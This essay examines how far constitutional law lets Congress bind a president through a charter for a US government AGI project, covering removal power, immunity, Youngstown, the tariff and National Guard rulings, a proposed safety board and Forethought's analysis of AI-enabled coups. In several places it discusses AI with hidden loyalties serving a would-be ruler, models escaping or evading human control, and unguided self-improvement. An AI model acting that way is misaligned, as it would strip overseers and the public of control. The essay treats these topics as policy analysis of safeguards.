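# Presidential immunity, removal power and legal limits on a US government AGI project

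## The constitutional background and an example charter for a national AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A national AGI project would be an effort to build or run AGI that the US government owns, directs or controls. If the United States began one under presidential direction, Congress would probably want to write its rules into a charter, the statute that creates the project and sets its powers, limits and overseers. The charter would be difficult to enforce against a president, who would choose the people who run the project, supervise the prosecutors who bring federal charges, and head the system that keeps the project's secrets.

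Some of the limits on a president are political, such as elections, the press, the president's own party, and officials who resign rather than go along. The legal limits depend on the Constitution and how the Supreme Court reads it, and the Court has lately moved in presidents' favor. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), it gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), it struck down limits on a president's power to dismiss the heads of federal agencies. A charter based on the law as it stood in 2023 could therefore fail in the provisions its drafters thought were strong.

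### How the branches share power

The Constitution divides federal power among Congress, the president and the courts, and lets each check the others. Congress makes the laws. The House of Representatives and the Senate must both pass a bill in the same words before the president signs or vetoes it. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress also creates federal departments and offices, and no agency may spend money that Congress has not appropriated. If a president commits serious wrongdoing, the House can impeach by majority vote, but removal requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

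Federal courts decide whether a statute or presidential order is lawful only when someone brings a case. That person must have standing, which means a concrete injury that a court can remedy. These requirements make a secret project hard to challenge, because the people endangered by an unlawful training run may never hear of it, and judges seldom accept a general fear of future harm, shared by the whole country, as an injury.

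Article II of the Constitution, which covers the presidency, opens by vesting "the executive Power" in a president. The president is also commander in chief of the armed forces, may pardon federal crimes, and, with the Senate's consent, makes treaties and appoints senior officials. The president must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed," which lawyers read both as a duty to obey statutes and as a source of authority over the officials who carry them out. Article II does not define executive power or, apart from impeachment, set out who may dismiss an official the Senate has confirmed, and these gaps have led to two centuries of argument.

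### The unitary executive doctrine

The unitary executive doctrine holds that all federal executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. Its supporters argue that because Article II opens by giving "the executive Power" to one person, Congress cannot give a share of it to someone whom that person does not control. The mildest version of the doctrine allows a president to dismiss any senior official who carries out federal law. Stronger versions also allow the president to tell such officials how to decide, or to make the decision personally even where a statute assigns it to someone else. NPR's *How an obscure legal theory shaped the immunity decision* (2025) described the most extreme reading as giving the president sole authority over the executive branch.

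The case for the doctrine rests largely on accountability. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner with a seven-year term, and if such a commissioner governs badly, the president can truthfully disclaim responsibility. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority in *Slaughter* that "the President must have the assistance of officers he can trust." The argument is strong for AGI, which could decide the outcome of a war. Many people who distrust a particular president would still rather have an elected commander in chief control it than a panel of unelected experts.

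Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, argues against the theory in *A President Unbound* (2026). He traces it to young lawyers in the Reagan administration, including Roberts, and notes that the Court rejected it by seven votes to one in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). Chief Justice William Rehnquist, a firm conservative, wrote in that case that the Court had never required the three branches to operate with absolute independence. On this view, Congress creates the agencies and may also give some of them a degree of independence from the White House. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made a related argument in her *Slaughter* dissent, writing that a regulatory commission's authority comes from Congress and so its work should not be treated as part of the president's own power.

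The doctrine prevailed 6–3 in *Slaughter*, but Chemerinsky calls the ruling's full implications unclear. He notes that Roberts left open whether Congress may still protect ordinary civil servants and some judges outside the regular federal courts from removal.

Even if courts fully accepted the doctrine that a president may dismiss anyone in the executive branch, statutes would remain binding. Most of the doctrine's defenders accept that the president must still execute the laws Congress passed, including a charter. But the doctrine could weaken a charter indirectly, because much of a statute's force inside the executive branch depends on managers who refuse unlawful orders, inspectors who report them, and prosecutors who bring charges. If a president can replace all of these people at will, the charter's limits remain law, but fewer people are in a position to insist on them.

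### Stopping an act and punishing it afterwards

Law can restrain a president before an act or after it. Before the act, a judge can issue an injunction, an order that forbids officials to go ahead. Courts usually direct such orders at the subordinates who would do the work, because they have long been reluctant to command a president in person. Congress can also refuse to fund the act, or a statute can require an official's signature, which the official can then decline to give. All of these restraints work only if somebody learns of the plan in time.

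Afterwards, the main tools are impeachment and criminal prosecution. The immunity ruling affects prosecution, because it makes a former president at least presumptively immune for official acts, meaning conduct within a president's responsibilities. Immunity is absolute only for a core of powers that belong to the president alone, so NPR's summary of the ruling as "absolute immunity" for official acts is too broad. Courts can still declare a presidential order unlawful and block it, so a president might lose in court over an order and still face no criminal penalty for having given it.

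For most government programs, a late remedy is often good enough. A court can, for example, order back pay for a worker whom an agency wrongly dismissed. But a conviction four years later cannot recall a dangerous AGI model that a national project has already copied onto thousands of machines, or undo what someone did with it. The charter for such a project therefore has to rely more than most statutes on preventing harm. Punishment still has some value, because the engineers and officers who would carry out an unlawful order may fear prosecution even if the president who gave it does not.

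### The federal role in frontier AI in December 2026

Private companies build the most capable American models, and the government's part in that work is limited and mostly voluntary. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, companies may choose to give federal agencies access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before release, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The agencies gain no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House completed its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework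 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

On June 5, in the same week as the order, Trump told reporters that the government might take equity stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of making them "a partnership in this revolution." Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, noted that this closely resembled an argument Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had made days before. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* a stake. Nothing had come of the plan by the autumn. In an interview published on October 1, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading labs but said of taking shares, "I might." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US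 might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in that company.

A 5% stake would not make a company a national AGI project, because a shareholder of that size collects dividends and casts a few votes but does not choose what the company trains. Such stakes are still relevant to a charter because they would give a president financial leverage over AI developers, and perhaps, depending on the terms, some say in how they operate, without any rules from Congress on how to use that influence.

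The closest thing to a national federal AI program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission's aim is narrower than AGI. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and commercial cloud services into one platform, then use it to train models for particular sciences and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. It gives the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 suitable scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

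A year later the mission had grown. Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that its goal was to double scientific productivity within a decade, and that its head, Under Secretary for Science Darío Gil, was defending it against reports that it drew money from other research. In October the Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the first year and described their purpose as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had by then pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Despite the department's reference to superintelligence, the program applies AI to research problems and has no mandate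 to build a general system.

Congress has had some part in the Genesis Mission. Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025) identifies section 50404 of the 2025 budget law as the mission's authorization. That section provided $150 million for AI partnerships between national laboratories and companies. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, says most of the funding for the mission's research teams comes from the Department of Energy's regular annual budget. Representative Mike Kennedy announced in a statement on Capitol Releases that he had introduced a GENESIS Act to write the mission into law.

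The president, however, sets the mission's internal rules. The secretary sends an annual report to the president through the White House science adviser and the budget director, and the order does not require the secretary to send it to Congress. Nobody outside the government can enforce the order in court, because its closing provisions expressly disclaim any such right. The same president or a later one could rewrite it by issuing another order. Congress's strongest control over the mission is the budget, since the whole effort depends on appropriations.

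Congress does not appear to have passed a statute creating a national AGI project, and even ordinary AI legislation has moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill stalled later that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the Democrats' gains in the November midterms could bring a federal standard for AI, but a standard for private developers would not be a charter for a government project.

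### The example charter

The example charter is therefore a hypothetical statute. Its eight clauses combine the kinds of control a cautious Congress might impose, and each depends on a different part of constitutional law.

1. The project may train and deploy only what the charter allows. Congress might, for instance, forbid training runs above a set size without prior safety tests, or ban any use of the system against domestic political opponents. The legal question is whether a president who thinks such a limit endangers national security must obey it anyway, or may fall back on powers that Article II grants directly.

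2. Misuse of the project's systems is a federal crime, whoever commits it. Could prosecutors ever try a former president for an order given in office? A further question concerns the people who carried the order out, since a president can pardon them.

3. A five-member safety board can halt a training run. Its members have for-cause protection, so the president may dismiss them only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. The question is whether Congress may protect officials with that much authority. The answer may depend on their rank: principal officers, whom the Senate confirms, answer directly to the president, while inferior officers work under the supervision of principal ones.

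4. A government corporation, meaning a company that a federal statute creates to carry out a public purpose, operates the project in place of a department. Its own directors, staff and accounts are supposed to keep daily decisions away from the White House. Would a court respect that separation, or treat the company as one more part of the executive branch?

5. Two congressional committees must approve before the project deploys its strongest model. Lawyers call a power of this kind a legislative veto, because one or both houses, or a committee, can block executive action without passing a law. The question is whether a committee vote can bind the executive branch when the full Congress has not acted and the president has had no bill to sign or veto.

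6. The project must report fully to the same committees, including on classified work. Here the dispute is over who controls national security information: whether Congress can compel its disclosure by statute, or a president may withhold it.

7. Congress grants money one year at a time and only for listed purposes. A president might spend it on something else, or refuse to spend it at all, which is called impoundment. The legal questions are whether either step is lawful and who, if anyone, has standing to challenge it.

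8. Certain uses require the consent of allied governments that contribute to the project. It is uncertain whether such a promise would bind a later president, whether Congress may make a military decision wait on a foreign government's approval, and whether an ally could enforce its rights in an American court.

Several of these clauses depend on one another. The committees in clause 5 cannot make an informed decision about approving a model without the reports in clause 6, and the board in clause 3 needs accurate test results from a corporation whose managers may owe their jobs to the president. If a court struck down one clause, it would also have to decide whether the others survive, a question known as severability. Judges ask whether the rest of the statute can work alone and whether Congress would have wanted it to. In clause 3, a court might remove only the protection against dismissal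 and keep the board and its power to halt a training run. The board could then still stop the project, but the president could replace its members at any time.

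## Published designs for a government AGI project and the checks they assume

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls on Congress to create a safety board similar to the one in clause 3 of the example charter. The paper assumes that the government has already brought frontier AI development into a single project under its direct control, and takes no position on whether the government should do this. The idea already had some official support in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

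A president might not need a new statute to start a government AGI project. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept defense contracts. Read literally, the Act would let the government direct so much computing power to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though she concedes that this reading is contested. A project started this way would have no charter unless Congress later wrote one.

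### The Safety Features design

Hastings-Woodhouse announces four priorities but sets out three. The project should keep testing how hard it is to make AI systems behave as intended (alignment) once they are more intelligent than people. It should stay able to abandon the race if the evidence turns bad, and it should plan from the start for what happens after AGI arrives. These priorities address accidents and war with rival states, and her seven safety features follow from them. She does not sort the features by how well they would hold up against a president, so the right-hand column below is an inference.

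| Safety feature | What it involves | Does it depend on people a president cannot dismiss? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular and emergency reports, a dissent channel, whistleblower protection | Not for warnings a president wants to hear; yes for complaints about the president's own decisions |
| Pause protocols | Staff, the board or the president can stop a training run | Only when the president wants to continue |
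| Board oversight | Experts approve or refuse major steps | Yes |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Inspectors check safety work; a separate team estimates the danger | Yes, if the findings are unwelcome |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rivals and prepare for crises, including power grabs inside the project | Not for foreign crises; yes for a power grab that the president leads |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with AI treaties | No, though it needs steady funding |
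| Automated research plan | Limits on letting AI systems speed up the project's own research | Yes, because the board approves the limits |

Much of the design would help a cautious president. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, at each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from CRITIC, a government message system dating from 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

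Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, any member of the technical staff could immediately stop a training run through a designated contact. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt alone, for instance during a diplomatic crisis, but would have no matching power to order a run to continue. The lack of that power is the design's main restraint on a president who wants to move quickly.

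The board would have its strongest control at four checkpoints: before a model's main training, after it, before staff use the model inside the project, and before the model gains access to new systems, data or computing power. At each, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. The project could not continue without a supermajority vote. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A president who opposed these pauses would therefore probably come into conflict with the board early.

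The checkpoint system requires the board's approval, which a board with no members could not give. Clause 3 of the example charter is weaker because it lets the board halt a run but does not require its approval to start one. If the board had no members, a run could start and the board could not halt it.

### What the precedents gave their members

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on three earlier bodies. One was the Interim Committee, set up within the Manhattan Project in 1945, which advised the president on nuclear matters, including the use of the bomb against Japan. Four physicists advised the committee, without full membership or binding powers. She treats the committee mainly as a precedent for civilian control, but wants the experts in her own design to have votes.

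The appointment rules come from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates and the Senate confirms up to five members, all recognized experts, with no more than three from one party. The department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but may reject them. Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the kind of binding authority that Hastings-Woodhouse wants. Its five commissioners make rules for reactors and nuclear materials and settle licensing disputes.

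The commission, however, mostly regulates commercial power plants. Congress created only an advisory board to oversee the government's own weapons sites. None of the three bodies had both a binding veto and authority over a secret national security program run for the president, so the proposed board would go further than any of the bodies it is modeled on.

Hastings-Woodhouse explains in detail how members would join the board but does not discuss how a president might dismiss them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's founding statute lets the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but *Slaughter* has put this kind of protection in serious doubt. Copying the commission's structure in 2026 therefore might not reproduce its independence.

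Her voting rules could make up for some of that. She suggests simple majorities for minor, reversible decisions and supermajorities for serious ones, such as resuming training after a pause, but doesn't specify the size of the board. If a five-member board needed two-thirds approval, four members would have to vote yes, and any two could block a training run. Suppose three members object and the president dismisses them. If the charter requires two-thirds of serving members, the remaining two can approve the run immediately. If it always requires four votes, the project has to wait until the Senate confirms at least two replacements. A fixed count would give a president less reason to dismiss members, even if the courts allowed no for-cause protection. The charter would also need to bar temporary members, and the fixed count would do little if the president's party controlled the Senate and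 confirmed new members quickly.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one Congress created for Afghanistan's reconstruction, but a president can generally remove an inspector general after giving Congress notice and reasons. She also mentions the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, though she thinks it lacks the technical skill for the job. Congress can remove the office's head, but a president cannot. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so the office could report on a dangerous training run but could not have the power to stop it.

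Hastings-Woodhouse says the concentration of power deserves serious consideration but leaves it outside her report's scope. Her proposed geopolitics division would still plan responses to emergencies, including "internal power grabs." She also recognizes that the board itself could hold too much power, so she would confine it to technical safety and leave strategic uses of AI to the wider policy establishment. Such a board could refuse to release a model that might escape human control, but it would have no clear authority over whether officials used a controllable model against the president's opponents.

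### Losing the need for human cooperation

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines that kind of misuse in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The paper's central argument is that AI could end leaders' dependence on other people. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society to some degree, whatever the constitution says. If AI could do all their work and obeyed one person or a small group, strikes and mass refusals would lose much of their force, and a leader could eventually do without even loyal supporters.

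Such refusals can stop an abuse of power without a court case, as one did during the Nixon administration. In 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the treasury secretary, locked the list in a safe and did nothing with it. No judge had to intervene, and the people on the list did not have to prove standing. If an AI system had held the tax files and followed White House instructions, the only obstacle would have been whatever rules its builders had put into it.

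In most federal programs, a law that courts can barely enforce may still work, because officials can delay an improper order, leak it or resign. Relying on an equally unenforceable charter for an AGI project would be much more dangerous if the project's AI systems took over the work of the people who might object.

Forethought recommends that governments use purchasing terms, regulation and legislation to require AI developers to audit models for hidden loyalties and to set rules against helping with a coup. It also recommends that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, forbid partisan use of government AI, buy military systems from more than one supplier, and ensure that no single person directs enough military AI to seize power. Under its proposals, governments should centralize only if they need to do so to reduce other risks, and should build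 protections against a coup into the plans for any centralized project.

Congress could easily adopt some of these checks. It can hire its own technical staff, and it regularly attaches conditions to military purchases. Limiting any one person's command would be much harder, because Article II makes one person, the president, commander in chief. Congress might require a second official to approve certain uses of military AI, but a president would argue that Congress cannot divide command of the armed forces. The courts have not ruled on such an arrangement.

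### Forecasts and legal assumptions in the argument

The claim that rulers need other people rests on history and is hard to dispute, but a large workforce restrains a leader only when its members understand their orders and can refuse them. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know what they were building, so they had no reason to object.

The claim that AI could replace those people is a forecast. Forethought assumes systems that surpass top human experts in the relevant fields, along with robots that can do the work of soldiers and manual laborers. It says these were well beyond the AI of early 2025, but that many researchers consider it plausible they could arrive within five or ten years. AI has advanced faster in office and laboratory work than in robotics. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models were producing most of the code at major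 AI companies. A national project might therefore need few engineers long before a president could do without soldiers, in which case the project's own staff would be the first human check to weaken.

Whether AI systems would obey a president over the law depends partly on engineering and partly on law. Forethought does not expect blind loyalty by default and thinks there would be pressure to make government systems follow the law. But a system trained to obey the law still needs an interpretation of what the law requires. Inside the executive branch, that usually comes from the Justice Department, whose leaders the president can dismiss. A charter could require the project's managers to follow any relevant court rulings, but there would often be none on new uses of AI.

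Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It replies that a leader cannot unilaterally remove some of them, including government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, and that good protections may keep a leader from seeing an opportunity. The point about oversight holds for Congress and the courts but is weaker for officials the president can replace. Terms of service protect the public only if the supplier is independent of the government. In a government-run project, the same officials would write the terms and use the system.

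An independent supplier can challenge the government in court. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its challenge to the Department of Defense's decision to label it a supply chain risk. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* discusses the case as part of a wider debate about autonomous weapons, intelligence work and contract terms that permit "any lawful use." Anthropic could sue because it was a separate company with its own losses. The director of a government laboratory who objected to the same use would probably have to comply or leave.

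### One project or several

These points support the main published criticism of a Manhattan Project for AI, that it would put one set of leaders in control of the most capable systems. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher when a single project leads the field. It is concerned about company executives and military officers as well as heads of state, so it does not treat private ownership as safe.

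Supporters of a central project can answer that power is already concentrated. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a handful of companies train the frontier models, and that voters did not choose those companies' leaders. She also sees a safety advantage in a single project, which could set one standard for pausing without the risk that a less careful domestic competitor would overtake it. Defenders of presidential control can add that a president faces elections and impeachment.

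Both sides have a case, and they partly address different dangers. A single project makes it easier for a president to slow development, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to resist a president who wants to press ahead. If separate companies own the models, a government that wants to misuse one must first persuade or force its owner, who can complain publicly or sue. That protection shrinks as the government gains more power over the companies, so recent proposals for private AI are also relevant to a national project.

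### New federal power over private models

In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which led the company to shut off access to both. Masnick wrote in Techdirt that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Earlier that week, Wheatley (2026) had reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems* that the company's chief executive wanted governments to have such a power, though he was asking for legislation.

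Anthropic then put its own version into a draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

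The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

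*一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a Chinese analysis, noted a provision in the draft that would stop other federal agencies and officials from halting a frontier model on their own. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. If he is right, a president could still avoid the court by using those powers, as the administration did in June.

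Cimino's main defense was that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that abuse was a real danger but argued that the government should be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court later, because some AI disasters cannot be undone. Hashim saw the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Being targeted may well explain Anthropic's motives, but it is also a reason to take the concern about abuse seriously. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* had called executive authority to approve models "ripe for abuse no matter the administration."

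The main rival to Anthropic's draft in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim judges the act stronger, in part because it sets licensing requirements for the outside evaluators who assess companies' models, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. After the criticism, Cimino promised to revise the draft's limits on state AI laws and said Anthropic would keep discussing the standard for blocking a model.

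*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out a broader plan on November 30. It calls for required risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei wants the limits on self-improvement to stop models from building better versions of themselves without human guidance. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic, as a small first step, will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors, and that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants federal rules to serve mostly as a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, which would leave some authority outside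 any president's control.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House could be unreceptive to an AI bill. A president can veto such a bill, and presumably has less reason to veto new authority over private companies than limits on the president's own project. Congress could therefore find it easier to pass the Amodei plan's rules for companies than the example charter's restraints.

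None of these proposals would transfer directly to a national AGI project. Anthropic's draft places a judge between the government and a private developer, but in a national project the government is the developer. The Commerce Department would have to sue another part of the same administration, and the president could tell it not to. A charter could instead require the project to convince a court before a major training run, as the checkpoint system does. Federal judges serve for life, and a president cannot dismiss them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges approve surveillance requests in secret, offers a partial model. But those judges apply legal standards similar to those for search warrants, and deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to train may not count as judicial work under the Constitution. Congress would face less constitutional risk if it asked judges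 to decide whether the project had followed the charter's procedures, including whether the board had voted.

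## The steel seizure and tariff rulings: whether a president must follow a statute

Clause 1 of the example charter, which limits what the project may train and deploy, works only if a president has to obey it. The leading Supreme Court case on whether presidents may act without Congress's permission arose from a labor dispute in the steel industry.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and their workers' union failed to agree on new contracts. Federal mediation also failed, and the union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, since nearly all weapons depended on steel. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to go on managing the mills for the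 government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The Supreme Court ruled on June 2, less than eight weeks after the seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, six justices held that Truman had acted unlawfully. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to give such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute gave Truman that power, and in 1947 Congress had refused to let presidents seize plants to prevent strikes. The Defense Production Act contained a seizure procedure, but the government had not used it, calling it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." Black also rejected the argument that Truman could order the seizure as commander in chief, writing that keeping labor disputes from stopping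 production was a job for lawmakers.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued in dissent that a president may act in an emergency to keep Congress's own defense programs going until Congress decides what to do. A president who believed a rival state was weeks from AGI would probably make a similar argument.

Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, a former attorney general. Jackson thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the matter, and he described three situations.

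A president who acts with Congress's authorization has the most power. If the charter allowed training runs up to a set size and the president ordered one within the limit, a challenger would generally have to show that the federal government as a whole lacked the power to do it.

Jackson described a "zone of twilight" where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president a power. In that zone, the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. A president who started an AGI project in December 2026, using government laboratories and general research funds, would probably be in this zone.

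A president who acts against Congress's expressed or implied will is in the weakest legal position. Courts can uphold the act only if the Constitution gives the president exclusive power over the subject. Jackson put the steel seizure in this group because Congress had passed laws on when the government could take private property, and Truman had followed none of them. A training run above the charter's limit would also fall in this group, so passing clause 1 would greatly weaken a president's legal case for such a run.

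Roberts cited *Youngstown* a dozen times in the 2024 immunity ruling. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States*, a law review essay, argues that he inverted Jackson's reasoning but left its limits on presidential power intact.

### The tariff ruling of 2026

In February 2026 the Court ruled against President Trump over the meaning of an emergency statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). To use it, a president must declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then imposed tariffs of at least 10% on goods from every trading partner, and at one point the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

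IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the statute does not authorize them. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The government's reading would also have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional, because the same words cover exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.

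Only three of the six, Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, a president who claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected in dissent that the Court had never applied the doctrine to foreign affairs. An AGI case would probably reopen that argument, because the government would present the project as a matter of national security.

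In the tariff case, the government conceded that presidents have no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime and claimed only that Congress had given permission, so the case did not involve open defiance of Congress. Even Kavanaugh, in dissent, noted that the president accepted a duty to stay within the limits Congress had set. To ignore clause 1, a president would need the much bolder theory that Article II permits what the charter forbids.

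On the day of the ruling, Trump ordered agencies to stop collecting the old tariffs and turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 to replace them. A 10% global tariff took effect four days later, according to the law firm Wiley in *Trump Imposes Section 122 Tariffs After Halting IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). Section 122 limits tariffs to a rate of 15% and a duration of 150 days. White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* describes an apparent plan to use those days to prepare tariffs under Section 301 of the same law, which take longer to impose but have no practical limit on size or duration.

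The 150 days ended on July 24, and new tariffs of 10% and 12.5% on most imports began that day, according to Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire*. The administration justified them as a response to forced labor abroad. In August, the states called them a third attempt at illegal tariffs, according to Law360's *25 States Sue Trump Over 3rd Round Of Global Tariffs*. The case was still before the trade court in late October.

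### The National Guard in Chicago

Two months before the tariff ruling, the Supreme Court read a military statute narrowly in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025). In October 2025 Trump had called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service to protect federal staff and property around Chicago, relying on a law that allows this when a president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. A lower court blocked the deployment, and the Supreme Court refused to lift the order.

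The Court concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military. The Posse Comitatus Act forbids the military to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. So Trump probably needed legal authority to use regular troops in Chicago before he could claim they were unable to do the job, and the administration had not identified any such authority.

The ruling was preliminary, and it left the president other options. Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, noted that the ruling did not address the Insurrection Act or the power presidents have long claimed to use regular troops to protect federal property. He thought it might lead to more use of regular troops.

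The Chicago case is encouraging for a ban on using the project's systems against political opponents, since the justices enforced a limit on military action at home. But it also suggests that a president might try to get around such a ban by having officials describe AI monitoring of protesters as protection for federal buildings and staff. The charter would therefore need to specify whether the ban covers protective work.

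### Starting a project under existing law

A president could begin an AGI effort before Congress wrote a charter, or abandon a chartered project and start again under a different law. The easiest way would be to hire willing companies with money Congress had already provided. Forcing unwilling companies to take part would require a statute, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 is the obvious candidate.

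A government project might use the Act's priority and allocation powers to get chips and data center capacity ahead of other customers. But before controlling the general civilian market in a material, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Congress let the Act's seizure powers lapse in 1953, including the slow procedure that Truman avoided. Most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them. The Act would not support a takeover of an AI company. It is unsettled whether the Act could force a developer to hand over a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned.

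Hastings-Woodhouse thought the Defense Production Act might allow the government to take nearly all the computing power for frontier AI. That would be a vast new use of an old statute, as the tariffs were. The government would have a stronger case than it had under IEEPA, because the Act expressly mentions allocation, and Roberts acknowledged that Congress may want presidents to have flexibility in national security. A court would probably be more willing to let the government require that a large order of chips be filled first than to let it divert nearly the whole supply.

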